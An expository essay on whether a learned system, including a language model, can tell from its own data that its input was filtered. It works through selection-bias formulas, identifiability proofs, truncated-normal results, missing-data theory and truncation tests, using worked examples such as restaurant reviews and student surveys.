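# Can a learned system detect from the inside that its input has been filtered?

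## Filtered input, distribution shift and self-monitoring: the basic ideas

A learned system, such as a statistical model, a language model or a person who reads the news, forms its expectations from examples. The examples that reach it have nearly always been filtered. Editors choose stories, survey firms reach some households and miss others, and companies that train language models remove text they consider harmful. A system can learn the filtered examples very well and still be wrong about the world they came from. The question is whether it can find this out from the inside, without anyone telling it.

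Online reviews are an everyday case. *The Extreme Distribution of Online Reviews*, a study of more than 280 million reviews on 25 platforms, found that people with extreme experiences are more likely to write one. Someone who has read a thousand reviews of a restaurant can guess the tone of the next review quite well. But most diners who found the meal acceptable didn't write a review, so the reader may have a poor idea of what diners in general think.

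### The filter as a formula

A *filter* is any process that decides which cases reach a learner. The *unfiltered population* is the set of cases the learner would see if nothing were held back, and p(x) is the share of that population made up of cases of kind x. The probability that the filter passes on a case of kind x is s(x). The cases that actually arrive form the *observed distribution*, q(x), and the three are related by

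q(x) = p(x)s(x) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(x)s(x) over all kinds of case. Z equals the share of all cases that get through, and dividing by it makes the values of q add up to one. The statistician Efromovich (2004), in *Density Estimation for Biased Data*, gives the same formula in other letters.

Suppose that a restaurant's diners hold one of three opinions and differ in how readily they write reviews:

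| Opinion | p(x), share of diners | s(x), chance of a review | p(x)s(x) | q(x), share of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Acceptable | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Excellent | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.60 |

Here Z is 0.20, so one diner in five writes a review. Most diners found the meal acceptable, but they wrote fewer than one in six of the reviews.

If s(x) is the same for every kind of case, q equals p and the filter only reduces the sample size. If s(x) is zero for some cases, the learner never sees them. Nick Bostrom's *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* illustrates this with an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. If a net cannot hold small fish, a catch of a hundred fish, all longer than six inches, is no evidence that the pond lacks small ones.

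Between the extremes, a learner that knows s can undo the filter. It divides each observed share by the matching s(x) and rescales the results to sum to one. For the restaurant, 0.25/0.50, 0.15/0.05 and 0.60/0.40 give 0.5, 3 and 1.5, which rescale to the true shares of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. Researchers sometimes choose a filter because they know its shape. Efromovich describes a survey of blue grama, a desert grass that grows in clusters. Counting blades over whole areas produced large measurement errors, so the researchers sampled along straight lines. A line is more likely to cross a big cluster than a small one, but that bias is easy to correct.

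If the learner does not know s, it has only q, and many different pairs of p and s produce the same q. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data from the observed distribution would determine it. For a learner with no other knowledge, p is not identifiable.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters that developers apply to real training text, using web sentences that mention people's gender or region of origin. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a blocklist of sexual vocabulary caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs caught 3.5% and 5.7% respectively. These rates cover only flagged sentences, so they are not values of s(x) for the web as a whole. They show that s can depend on whom a sentence mentions, and that filters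 can differ in which group they catch more often.

### When the filter was in place

How easily a learned system can notice a filter depends heavily on when the filtering began. A filter present throughout learning is the hardest to notice, because the system has no unfiltered experience to compare with its current input. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built language models of this kind by removing text related to dangerous biology before training. Their stricter filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The resulting models lacked the targeted knowledge, but their unrelated abilities showed no measurable loss. The researchers could see the gap because they had also trained a model on the unfiltered data and had a test on the missing subject. They did not examine whether the filtered models could tell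 that something was absent. Their result does show that a model can score well on general tests despite a large, deliberate gap in its training data.

A learner has a better chance of detecting a filter that begins after learning, because it can compare new input with what it saw before. If a restaurant review site starts to hide one-star reviews in June, a regular reader who remembers the mix from the spring may notice that the complaints have stopped. Software can make the same comparison with a statistical test for distribution shift. But the comparison shows only that the input has changed, which could also happen if the restaurants had improved.

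The remaining possibility is that someone lifts the filter after learning. The system formed its expectations on q and now receives inputs from p, including unfamiliar kinds of cases. The system may be unable to use the missing evidence even now that it is available. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) studies changes between training data and later data, whatever their cause, and gives a small example. A classifier must sort points on a plane using either their horizontal or their vertical position, and only one of the two will work on the new data.

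In one version of the example, the wrong choice does badly on the training data, so the training data are enough to rule it out. In a second version, both choices work in training, but the wrong one puts the new points far from anything the classifier has seen, so unlabelled new points are enough to rule it out. In a third, the two choices look equally good on both the training data and the unlabelled new points. More data of either kind won't show which choice is right, so someone has to label at least a few of the new points.

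### Evidence from inside and from outside

"From the inside" covers access to three things. The first is the data the system has received, including any memory of earlier data. The second is its internal states. In a neural network, these are the numbers it computes while processing an input, along with its confidence, which is the probability it assigns to an answer. The third is its *self-reports*, which are its answers to questions about its own state, input or reliability.

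A system's self-reports may not match its internal states. An engineer can read a network's internal numbers without using its self-reports, and a language model can produce a fluent sentence about its own uncertainty that has little to do with those numbers, because its training text is full of people talking about their uncertainty. Internal states and self-reports both derive from the data the system received and whatever its designers built in, so they cannot carry information about a filter unless it came from one of those sources.

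A large survey error from 2021 shows the main forms that evidence from outside takes. The Delphi-Facebook survey collected about 250,000 responses a week on whether American adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) found that by May the survey's estimate was 17 percentage points too high. This was a *systematic error*, a mistake about the unfiltered population that more data from the same filter does not reduce. The large sample made the problem worse in one respect by shrinking the margin of error around the wrong figure.

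Figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, an independent source, exposed the problem, as did a much smaller but carefully drawn panel. Nothing in the responses themselves had revealed it. The panel served as a *reference sample*, meaning data known to have escaped the filter, against which other data can be compared. It had escaped this survey's filter but not every filter, since people can decline to join a panel too. Records of how each survey recruited its respondents helped to explain the gap.

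Evidence counts as outside evidence only if it did not pass through the same filter. The *Primer* quotes Francis Bacon's story about a man whose hosts in a temple showed him a picture of people who had made vows to the gods and then escaped shipwreck. He asked where they had painted those who made vows and drowned. His hosts could have answered him with a list of missing sailors, but not with more pictures of survivors.

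### Error, shift and confidence

*Prediction error* is the average gap between what a system predicts and what it then observes. The reader of restaurant reviews expects 60 of the next 100 reviews to give a rating of "excellent", and about 60 do. The reader would expect the same of the next 100 diners, but only 30 of them would give that rating. As long as the reader sees only reviews, this mistake doesn't raise the prediction error, so a low prediction error doesn't rule out systematic error.

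*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it later receives. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes more generally that perfect behaviour on the training data need not constrain behaviour on inputs it did not cover.

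Researchers distinguish several forms of shift, and the formula for q shows which of them a filter produces. Divide each case into an input and a label, such as the price of a meal and the diner's opinion of it:

- If s depends only on the input, the relation from input to label survives in the filtered data and only the mix of inputs changes. This is *covariate shift*.
- If s depends only on the label, the mix of labels changes, but the typical inputs for each label stay the same. This is *label shift*.
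- If s depends on both, the relation itself can change, which is *concept shift*. A site that hides bad reviews of expensive restaurants makes price look like a better sign of quality than it is.

The last form is the most damaging for a learner, because even the rule it extracts from its data may be false outside them.

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is always relative to a particular set of cases. The review reader who gives a 60% chance that the next opinion will be excellent is well calibrated when predicting reviews but badly overconfident when predicting the opinions of diners.

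A *silent failure* is a wrong output that triggers no error message, drop in confidence or other alarm. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes one in a personal-assistant system built on language models. A logging bug saved the text of an error page in place of the day's news signals. The language model turned that text into an industry analysis about a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest, and every automated test passed.

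### How often failures raise no alarm

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classified 36 incidents from public records as immediate (an alert fires within minutes), delayed (someone discovers the failure within hours to days) or silent (the failure is found only through an audit, a user complaint or a manual review, typically weeks or months later). The records included court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers, company postmortems and press reports. Nineteen of the 36 incidents (53%) were silent. This figure excludes 14 composite cases that Bajaj added to illustrate types of failure with few public examples.

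The share of failures that were silent varies widely by type. None of the four infrastructure failures, such as outages, was silent, while eight of the 13 safety and compliance failures were. All five evaluation failures, in which the measuring system itself breaks, were also silent, but Bajaj treats these as silent by definition. Without them, the share falls to 14 of 31, or 45%.

The labels are less certain than the percentage suggests. Bajaj assigned them alone. A second engineer sorted 20 of the incidents into types of failure and agreed every time, but did not check the silent label. Deciding which incidents count as silent is also hard. The study opens with the New York lawyer who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented, and presents this as a failure in which no alert fired, but its list of sample incidents labels the case delayed. Another of its sources is the inquiry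 into the British Post Office's Horizon system, which was conventional accounting software that did not learn from data. With only 36 cases, even a random sample would leave a range of roughly 37% to 68%.

The incidents are also not a random sample, because a failure had to come to light and leave a public record before Bajaj could count it. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the systems that serve language models to users, argues that silent failures are under-represented in such records because nothing prompts anyone to report them. Wu notes the same limit in a collection of 22 silent incidents from one system, which leaves out any failure that was still silent when the study ended. These omissions lower the count of silent failures. Court cases and regulatory filings may raise it, because they favour failures that did serious harm, and a failure that runs unnoticed for months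 has more time to do harm than a crash that engineers fix within the hour. The 53% therefore describes the public record and is not an estimate for AI failures in general. It covers silent failures of every cause, with no separate figure for those caused by filtered data.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a language model annotate 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It tagged 62,557 of them as involving some failure, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Many of the conversations contain only one request and one answer, so the user had no later turn in which to object. Among longer conversations, the share falls to 50%. Newer models failed much less often when the researchers gave them a sample of the same requests, but most of the remaining failures were still invisible in this sense.

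Bajaj's distinction between two reasons for silence is more useful for the problem of filters. Blindness is *incidental* when the available signals could have revealed the failure but nobody had set up a monitor to look at them. Bajaj puts most of the evaluation, integration and model-drift failures in this group. Blindness is *structural* when no function of the available signals separates the failing system from a healthy one. The study's example is a bug that made a widely used library for training language models miscalculate a correction while every training curve looked normal. A contributor found it by comparing the code with a published specification, which came from outside the training run. A learner whose data passed through an unknown filter from the start may be structurally blind to the filter in the same way.

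## Why observations alone cannot reveal an unknown filter

A reader who knows how likely each kind of diner is to write a review can infer the mix of diners from the reviews. Without that knowledge, unlimited reviews arriving independently through the same unchanging filter would tell the reader only the exact distribution of reviews, q(x). A few lines of algebra show that many combinations of population and filter produce the same q(x), so the reviews give no reason to prefer one of these combinations over another.

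### The proof

Take any candidate population p(x) that contains every kind of case the learner has seen, and suppose that the ratio q(x)/p(x) never exceeds some number C. Now define a filter:

s(x) = q(x) / (C p(x))

This is a possible filter because s(x) always lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying the population by the filter gives p(x)s(x) = q(x)/C. The values of q add up to one, so the total share that gets through, Z, is 1/C. Dividing q(x)/C by Z gives q(x), so the candidate population seen through this filter produces exactly the observed distribution.

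The argument works for every p that meets the condition, including q itself. If p = q, the ratio is 1 everywhere and C can be 1, so s(x) is 1 for every case, which means there is no filter. The hypothesis that the world matches the data and nothing is missing therefore fits any observations. A learner that always prefers the simplest explanation will always choose this hypothesis, even when it is false.

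For all three restaurants below, 25% of the reviews are bad, 15% are acceptable and 60% are excellent. The second is the restaurant from the earlier example.

| Restaurant | Diners: bad / acceptable / excellent | Chance of a review: bad / acceptable / excellent | Share of diners who write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone writes | 25% / 15% / 60% | 100% / 100% / 100% | 100% |
| Most meals acceptable | 10% / 60% / 30% | 50% / 5% / 40% | 20% |
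| Most meals bad | 85% / 3% / 12% | 6% / 100% / 100% | 20% |

It is easier to see why this happens if the population is split into the cases that get through and the cases that don't:

p(x) = Z q(x) + (1 − Z) r(x)

Here r(x) is the distribution of the hidden cases, which can be any distribution because the learner never sees a hidden case. In the third restaurant, every diner who stayed silent had a bad meal. If the reader learned from the restaurant's till that only 20% of diners write reviews, they could rule out the first restaurant but could not choose between the other two. The share of bad meals could still be anything from 5% to 85%.

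The observations do exclude some populations. A filter can remove cases but can't create them, so a restaurant where nobody had a bad meal could not have produced these reviews. Any population that could have produced q must also meet the condition on the ratio, because q(x)/p(x) equals s(x)/Z, which is at most 1/Z since s(x) is at most 1. The data therefore leave open exactly the populations that meet this condition.

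Neither more data nor a cleverer analysis can narrow this set. If two combinations of population and filter produce the same q, then every possible sample has the same probability under both. A statistical test that raises an alarm in 90% of samples from a filtered world will therefore also raise an alarm in 90% of samples from an unfiltered world with the same q.

The same goes for a learned system's internal states, its confidence, any estimate it makes of its own accuracy without labels, and its answer to the question "Has your input been filtered?" If its designers built it the same way in both worlds, the system will answer "yes" equally often in both, so its answer carries no information about which world it is in, even if it happens to be right.

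### A filter that leaves no mark

Some filters leave a visible trace in the data, such as a gap or a sharp edge. With Eddington's net, for example, the catch stops abruptly at six inches. But a filter can also be smooth, leaving no such gap or edge.

Let the population follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. Let the filter be

s(x) = exp(−(x − 1)²/2)

This filter passes every case at x = 1 and fewer cases further away: about 61% of those at 0 and 14% of those at −1. Apart from a constant factor, the population's curve is exp(−x²/2), so multiplying it by the filter means adding the exponents:

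−x²/2 − (x − 1)²/2 = −(x − 0.5)² − 0.25

The first term on the right is the exponent of a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 0.5. The second term is a constant that affects only the share of cases that get through, which is exp(−0.25)/√2, or about 55%.

The learner thus sees a perfect bell curve, with no gap, edge or dent. The data are normal, so they would pass any test of normality. But the learner overestimates the population mean by half a standard deviation and puts the variance at half its true value. Cases below −1 make up 16% of the population but only 1.7% of what the learner sees. However large the sample, the learner cannot distinguish this situation from one in which the population really has mean 0.5 and variance 0.5 and nothing is missing.

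Other normal populations fit as well. If the population has mean 2 and variance 1 and the filter is exp(−(x + 1)²/2), the observed distribution is again normal with mean 0.5 and variance 0.5, though only 7.5% of cases get through. Any population mean m gives the same observed distribution if the filter is centred at 1 − m. So even a learner who knew that the population was normal with variance 1, and that the filter had this bell shape but not its centre, could not determine the population's mean.

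### Normal populations with an unknown cut-off

Statisticians have worked on a related problem since the nineteenth century. In 1897 Francis Galton studied the speeds of American trotting horses using a register that included only horses that could trot a mile in two and a half minutes or less. Nobody kept records of the slower horses, so Galton did not know how many there were. He assumed that the speeds of all trotters followed a normal distribution and estimated its mean and spread from the fast ones.

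Galton knew where the cut-off was, which matters a great deal. *Efficient Statistics, in High Dimensions, from Truncated Samples* (Daskalakis, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2018) studies *truncation*, in which a filter passes every value inside some set and none outside it. The paper proves that a learner who can check whether any given value belongs to the set can estimate a normal population to any desired accuracy, even if the filter passes only 1% of cases.

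If the set is unknown, the learner may be unable to recover the population accurately, even when it knows that the population is normal. Their second theorem measures error by *total variation distance*, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the filter passes a share α of the population, no method can guarantee an error below (1 − α)/2, however many samples it receives. The limit is 0.25 for a filter that passes half of all cases and 0.495 for one that passes 1%.

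The proof uses the same filter as the general argument. Take two normal populations, p₁ and p₂, whose curves overlap by an area α. In the first world, the population is p₁, and the filter keeps a case at x with probability p₂(x)/p₁(x) wherever the second curve is lower, and keeps everything elsewhere. In the second world, p₁ and p₂ are swapped. In both worlds, only the overlap between the curves survives, so the learner sees the same distribution. It must therefore reach the same conclusion in both, and no single answer can be close to two populations that are far apart.

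For example, two normal populations with variance 1 and means 0 and 1.35 overlap by about half. A learner who guesses a mean of 0.67, about halfway between them, has an error of about 0.26 whichever population is the true one, just above the theoretical minimum.

Truncation, however, allows no intermediate probabilities, because a value is either in the set or out of it. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore build a set of finely scattered points by including each point on the line at random with the required probability. A sample from a continuous distribution almost never contains the same value twice, so the learner cannot check whether the filter treats a value consistently.

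Few real cut-offs look like that. Galton's register kept a whole range of speeds, and within an unbroken range the shape of the curve can show which normal distribution it came from. A set made of small intervals is more realistic than dust, but if the intervals are tiny, the learner still needs an enormous sample before two values fall into the same one. The theorem is best read as a statement about all possible truncation sets, namely that for any sample size, some set is fine enough to make that sample too small. The smooth filter in the previous example creates the problem without such a finely divided set.

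### Testing whether the mean is zero

A learner might find it easier to answer a yes-or-no question about a population than to estimate the whole population. In *Gaussian Mean Testing under Truncation*, Canonne, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked when a learner can tell whether the mean of a normal population is zero or at least a certain distance from zero. The population has d dimensions and a known spread, and the filter hides only a small share of it.

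If the learner knows which values the filter hides, a number of samples proportional to √d is always enough. If it doesn't, the answer depends on how the hidden share compares with the distance:

- When the hidden share is much smaller than the distance, an ordinary test still works with about √d samples.
- When the two are close, the requirement jumps to a number proportional to d, which is as many as the learner would need to estimate the mean itself.
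- When the hidden share is about as large as the distance or larger, no number of samples is enough. This last part follows from the 2018 proof.

In a normal population, extreme values are so rare that hiding a few cases can't move the mean very far. Wang, Oliveira and Gouleakis (2026) dropped the assumption of normality in *Mean Testing under Truncation beyond Gaussian* and found that a filter can then conceal much more.

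Suppose 1% of cases have the value 10 and the rest have the value 0, so the mean is 0.1. A filter that removes the 1% leaves only zeros, so the observed mean is 0. An unfiltered population of all zeros would look exactly the same. If the cases are households in a town and the values are fire damage in thousands of dollars, the learner sees the same data it would see if no household had any fire damage.

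The standard deviation of this population is almost 1, so hiding 1% of cases moves the mean by a tenth of a standard deviation. In a normal population, hiding 1% of cases can shift the mean by at most about 0.027 standard deviations, by removing the top 1%. Even smaller filters can shift the mean if the values they hide are rarer and larger. If one case in 10,000 has the value 100, removing those cases lowers the mean by 0.01.

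Wang and colleagues also proved that a filter that hides 1% of cases cannot move the mean by more than a fifth of a standard deviation. Given enough samples, their test works once the true mean is more than two fifths of a standard deviation from zero. But the learner can use this limit only if it knows that the filter hides no more than 1% of cases, and it can't learn that from the observations, for the reasons given in the general proof.

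### When the gaps are visible

So far the learner has had no sign that anything is missing. A statistician with a half-completed questionnaire is better off, because they can see the blanks and ask whether they bias the results.

Mohan and Pearl (2019), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, use the example of a school study of age, gender and obesity in which some students don't reveal their weight. If the students who refuse are mostly rebellious teenagers, the blanks depend on age, which the school has recorded. Statisticians use the slightly misleading name *missing at random* for data in which the chance of a blank depends only on recorded values. If obese students leave the question blank because they are embarrassed, the blanks depend on the missing weights themselves, and the data are *missing not at random*. An analyst can correct for the first kind of blank by comparing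 students of the same age, but the second kind biases the result even within an age group.

It would be useful to know which kind one has, but the data may fit both equally well. Suppose that 1,000 students have the same age and gender, and that 600 of them report their weight:

| | Missing at random | Missing not at random |
|---|---|---|
| Obese students | 200 | 360 |
| Share of obese students who report | 60% | 33% |
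| Other students | 800 | 640 |
| Share of other students who report | 60% | 75% |
| Reports from obese students | 120 | 120 |
| Reports from other students | 480 | 480 |
| Blanks | 400 | 400 |

The school can see only the last three rows, which are the same in both columns. But the true rate of obesity is 20% in one column and 36% in the other.

*Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) argues that for any model in which the blanks depend on the hidden values, there is another that fits the data equally well and in which the blanks depend only on recorded values. The fitted model has three parts: how often each arrangement of blanks occurs, how the recorded values are distributed within each arrangement, and how the missing values are distributed given everything else. Only the first two affect the probability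 of the recorded data, because the probabilities of all the values a blank could stand for add up to one whatever the third part looks like. The analyst can therefore replace the third part with a version in which the missing values follow the same pattern as the recorded ones, without changing the fit.

Gill, van der Laan and Robins had reached a similar conclusion in 1997. As Robins (2015) summarises their theorem, if every case has some chance of being complete, the assumption that data are missing at random is compatible with every possible distribution of recorded data, so no observation could count against it.

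Some kinds of incomplete record are exceptions. In *On the testability of the CAR assumption*, Cator examines *coarsening at random*, which generalises missing at random to records that narrow down a value without giving it exactly. The assumption is testable for "current status" data, where a researcher checks each subject once and learns only whether an event, such as an infection, has already happened. It remains untestable for the more common records in which a study ends before the event occurs.

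### A correction to the 2008 result

Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa (2026), in *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random*, found that the 2008 construction needs correcting. In its general form, it fills in the missing values using the fitted model's description of the whole population. The resulting model always fits the recorded data as well as the original does, but under it the data aren't always missing at random.

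In the school example, the second model puts obesity at 36% overall. Filling the 400 blanks at that rate adds 144 obese students to the 120 who reported, making 264. Blanks then account for 55% of the obese students but only 35% of the others, so whether an answer is blank still depends on obesity. To get a model in which answers are missing at random, the analyst has to fill the blanks at the 20% rate found among those who reported, which lowers the overall obesity rate from 36% to 20%.

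Morikawa and colleagues extend a result that Kano published in 2014, giving the exact condition under which the population can stay the same. Filling in the missing values from the true population model must reproduce the original population. When this condition fails, a counterpart that fits equally well may still exist, but it describes a different population. This correction does not change the main conclusion, but it makes the problem worse, because the two models that the data cannot distinguish usually differ about the population as well as about why values are missing.

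They don't always imply different things about the world, though. Another of the paper's examples amounts to a survey with three yes-or-no questions whose answers are as random as coin tosses. A third of people answer everything, a third skip only the last question, and a third stop after the first. Among those who skip only the last question, 75% would have answered yes to it, compared with 25% of those who stop after the first. These two distortions cancel, so the recorded data look exactly as they would if people skipped questions at random. An analyst who assumes random skipping gets the population right and is wrong only about how each group that skipped questions would have answered.

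Researchers do test whether data are missing at random, but Molenberghs and colleagues point out that such a test is valid only if the specific alternative model behind it is correct, which the data can't establish. The 2026 paper proposes its own test and reports a similar difficulty. The test checks two assumptions together, that the population is normally distributed and that the blanks satisfy the new condition, so a rejection doesn't show which one failed. In one set of simulations with 1,000 cases each, the blanks were completely random but the population had heavier tails than a normal distribution, and the test rejected in 97.6% of runs.

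### Claims that no data can refute

Mohan and Pearl draw the assumed causes of each blank as a diagram, with arrows from causes to effects, and ask which features of the diagram the data could contradict. One of their theorems shows that no data can refute the claim that the blanks in a variable are unrelated to that variable's own values once other variables are taken into account.

The simplest case has a single variable, such as income. To check whether people with high incomes are more likely to leave the question blank, an analyst would have to compare the incomes of those who answered with the incomes of those who didn't, but the second group's incomes are missing. If the analyst fills them in by assuming that the two groups are alike, the completed table will show that they are alike whatever the data, so the comparison doesn't test the assumption. If the very rich and the very poor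 both prefer not to answer, even infinitely many responses won't reveal the true distribution of income.

The choice between untestable assumptions matters in practice because different assumptions call for different calculations. The paper compares two diagrams. In the first, whether X is missing is unrelated to its value among cases that share the same value of a second variable, Y. In the second, whether X is missing is unrelated to its value across all cases. No data can distinguish between the two diagrams. But under the first, the analyst should estimate X separately for each value of Y and then average the results, while under the second, the analyst should use the recorded values of X as they stand. According to the paper, no universal algorithm can find the right estimate from the data without also being given the diagram.

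Some related claims are testable. When two or more variables have blanks, an analyst can check whether the blanks in one are related to the recorded values of another. This check can refute a strict version of missing at random but can't confirm it. The analyst can't check whether a blank is related to the missing value itself, which is the relationship that matters when a learner is trying to detect a filter.

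### Can a prior on filters help?

A Bayesian might object that a reasoner doesn't have to prove which combination of population and filter is true. It can give each combination a prior probability, update on the data and act on the result. If filters are common, it can start out suspecting one.

This is sensible, but it doesn't make the observations more informative. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds between two hypotheses by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. Two combinations that produce the same q give every sample the same probability, so the ratio is exactly 1. A reasoner who starts with odds of three to one against a filter will still have those odds after a billion observations.

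The overall probability of a filter can still change, because the data may eliminate other hypotheses. Suppose that a reasoner considers three explanations for the smooth-filter data:

| Hypothesis | Prior | After a very large sample |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 1, no filter | 60% | 0% |
| Mean 0.5, variance 0.5, no filter | 30% | 75% |
| Mean 0, variance 1, smooth filter | 10% | 25% |

The data refute the first hypothesis, which raises the probability of a filter from 10% to 25%. But the odds between the two remaining hypotheses remain three to one. The 25% comes from the prior, so a reasoner with a different prior would reach a different probability, and further observations would not change it.

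Another Bayesian reply is to ignore the filter and update on what arrives. According to *Updating Probabilities*, whether this is legitimate depends on coarsening at random, the condition that Cator studied. This condition requires the chance of receiving a particular piece of evidence to be the same in every state of the world that the evidence leaves open.

The Monty Hall puzzle shows what happens when the condition fails. A contestant picks door 1 of three, and the host, who knows where the car is and never reveals it, opens door 3 to show a goat. If the car is behind door 2, the host had to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he could have opened either door 2 or door 3. If he chooses between them at random, the probability that the car is behind door 2 is 2/3. If he opens door 3 whenever he can, the probability is 1/2, and if he opens it only when forced to, the probability is 1. The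 contestant sees the same open door in each case, so cannot tell from it which rule the host follows or which probability is correct.

A prior is useful when it contains real knowledge about the population or the filter. If the reasoner in the table knew from another source that the population's variance is 1, it could rule out the second hypothesis before seeing any data. The same observations would then make a filter almost certain.

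## What prior knowledge makes a filter detectable

A filter that one learner cannot detect may be obvious to another that knows more about the population. That knowledge may be an exact description of the population, or something as weak as the fact that its curve has no sudden jumps.

### A known population

Suppose a sensor's readings are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and a fault discards every reading below −1. The remaining 84% have a mean of about 0.29. The mean of 100 unfiltered readings has a standard error of 0.1, so a learner who knows the original distribution and receives 100 filtered readings will typically find their mean about 2.9 standard errors too high. Only about 0.4% of unfiltered samples would have a mean that far from 0.

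The absence of low readings is even stronger evidence. About 16% of unfiltered readings fall below −1, so the chance that none of 100 does is 0.841 to the power of 100, or about three in 100 million.

A different fault could leave the mean unchanged. If the sensor discards every reading more than 1.41 from zero, 84% still get through and their mean is still 0, but the average squared reading falls from 1 to about 0.5. A learner should therefore check both the mean and the average square. Checking the mean would also catch the smooth filter that was undetectable when the population was unknown, because that filter moves the mean by five standard errors in a sample of 100.

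These checks are only as reliable as the learner's knowledge of the population. If the unfiltered readings have a mean of 0.29, perhaps because of a calibration error, the first check will usually raise a false alarm. If they have a mean of −0.5, removing those below −1 raises the mean of the rest to almost exactly 0, and the first check finds nothing wrong.

If the learner knows only that the population is normal, it has to estimate the mean and variance from the readings, which gives about 0.29 and 0.63. These estimates already include the shift, so the only evidence left is the shape of the distribution, especially the sharp edge at −1. A normal population with this mean and variance would put about 5% of readings below −1, and the chance that 100 readings include none is under 1%. That is enough to suspect a filter, but it is far weaker evidence than the earlier chance of three in 100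 million.

### Filters with simple shapes

*Testing Convex Truncation* (De, Nadimpalli and Servedio, 2023) studies cases with n numerical features, each of which independently follows a standard normal distribution unless a filter has removed the cases outside some unknown *convex* set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A ball, a box and everything on one side of a flat boundary are convex, but a ring and a crescent are not.

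Their test resembles the two checks on the sensor. It first checks whether the mean of the cases is too far from zero, which would happen if the filter favoured one side. It then sums the squares of each case's n numbers and averages the totals. Without a filter, the average is n. A convex filter centred on zero lowers this average by at least a fixed multiple of ε, the share of cases the filter hides.

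The test needs on the order of n/ε² cases. The total for a single case varies by about √(2n), so the average over T cases varies by about √(2n/T), which must be small compared with ε. Suppose there are 100 features and a filter hides the 10% of cases that are most extreme on one of them. The average total falls only from 100 to 99.62, while the totals for individual cases vary by about 14. The test needs about 12,700 cases for the difference to reach three standard errors, compared with about 130 if there were only one feature.

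The paper also proves that any test needs at least about n/ε cases. The proof uses a filter that cuts off extreme cases along a random direction unknown to the learner. Still, detecting a convex filter takes far fewer cases than working out its shape. The best known methods for learning a normal population through an unknown convex filter need around n^√n cases, or 10²⁰ for 100 features.

The test is sensitive to small errors about the population. If each of the 100 features had a variance of 0.99, the average for an unfiltered sample would be 99, a larger drop from 100 than the filter in the example could cause. The test also assumes that the filter is convex. A filter that removes ordinary cases from the middle is not convex and raises the average, so the test would not flag the sample.

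Allowing for any combination of convex sets doesn't work either, because these combinations include finely scattered sets like the one in the 2018 proof. No fixed number of samples is enough to detect those, even for a learner that knows the population exactly.

De, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Low-Degree Truncation*, considered filters that compute a score for each case and pass the cases that reach a threshold. A score of *degree* 1 is a weighted sum of the features, such as a bank might compute from income and savings. A score of degree 2 can also include products of two features, and a score of degree d can include products of up to d. "Low-degree" means that d is small.

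Suppose a filter looks at two yes-or-no features, coded as +1 and −1, and passes a case only if they agree. If each feature is a fair coin toss in the population, each is still +1 half the time after filtering, so neither looks suspicious alone. But their product, which averages 0 in the population, is always +1 after filtering.

The test computes the average of every product of up to d features. These roughly n^d averages are each noisy, so the test splits the sample in two, multiplies each average from one half by the corresponding average from the other, and adds up the results. Chance deviations in the two halves are independent, so they tend to cancel, while the effects of a filter appear in both halves and accumulate.

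For a fixed hidden share, about n^(d/2) cases are enough, where n is the number of features and d is the degree, and the paper proves that no method can do better in general. With 100 features, degree 1 takes about 10 cases, degree 2 about 100 and degree 3 about 1,000, each multiplied by a constant. Knowing the population greatly reduces the number of cases needed even for degree 1, where the filter is a single flat cut. *Distribution-Free Halfspace Testing with Samples* (2026) proves that a learner with no knowledge of the population needs at least about n/ε cases to test whether they all lie on one side of such a cut.

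If the filter's degree is higher than the learner assumes, a filtered sample can pass the test. For example, a filter that requires the product of three features to be +1 leaves every feature and every pair of features looking perfectly random. The test can also flag an unfiltered sample if the features are not independent in the population. "Doctor" and "hospital" often occur together in unfiltered text, and the test would attribute that to a filter.

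*Testing Junta Truncation* (He and Nadimpalli, 2023) also restricts the filter, which can depend on only k of the n yes-or-no features. The number of samples needed to detect it then rises steeply with k, but only with the logarithm of the number of possible groups of k features. With 1,000 features there are about 166 million groups of three, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 19. A learner can therefore check for a very large number of possible filters with relatively few samples if each filter is simple.

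### An unknown population behind a simple filter

A learner does not need to know the population's mean and variance if it knows that the population is normal and the filter is simple. Shah and Jaiswal (1966) showed how to recover a one-dimensional normal distribution when the filter keeps only values in an unknown interval. *Efficient Truncated Statistics with Unknown Truncation* (Kontonis, Tzamos and Zampetakis, 2019) generalised this to many dimensions and other families of sets.

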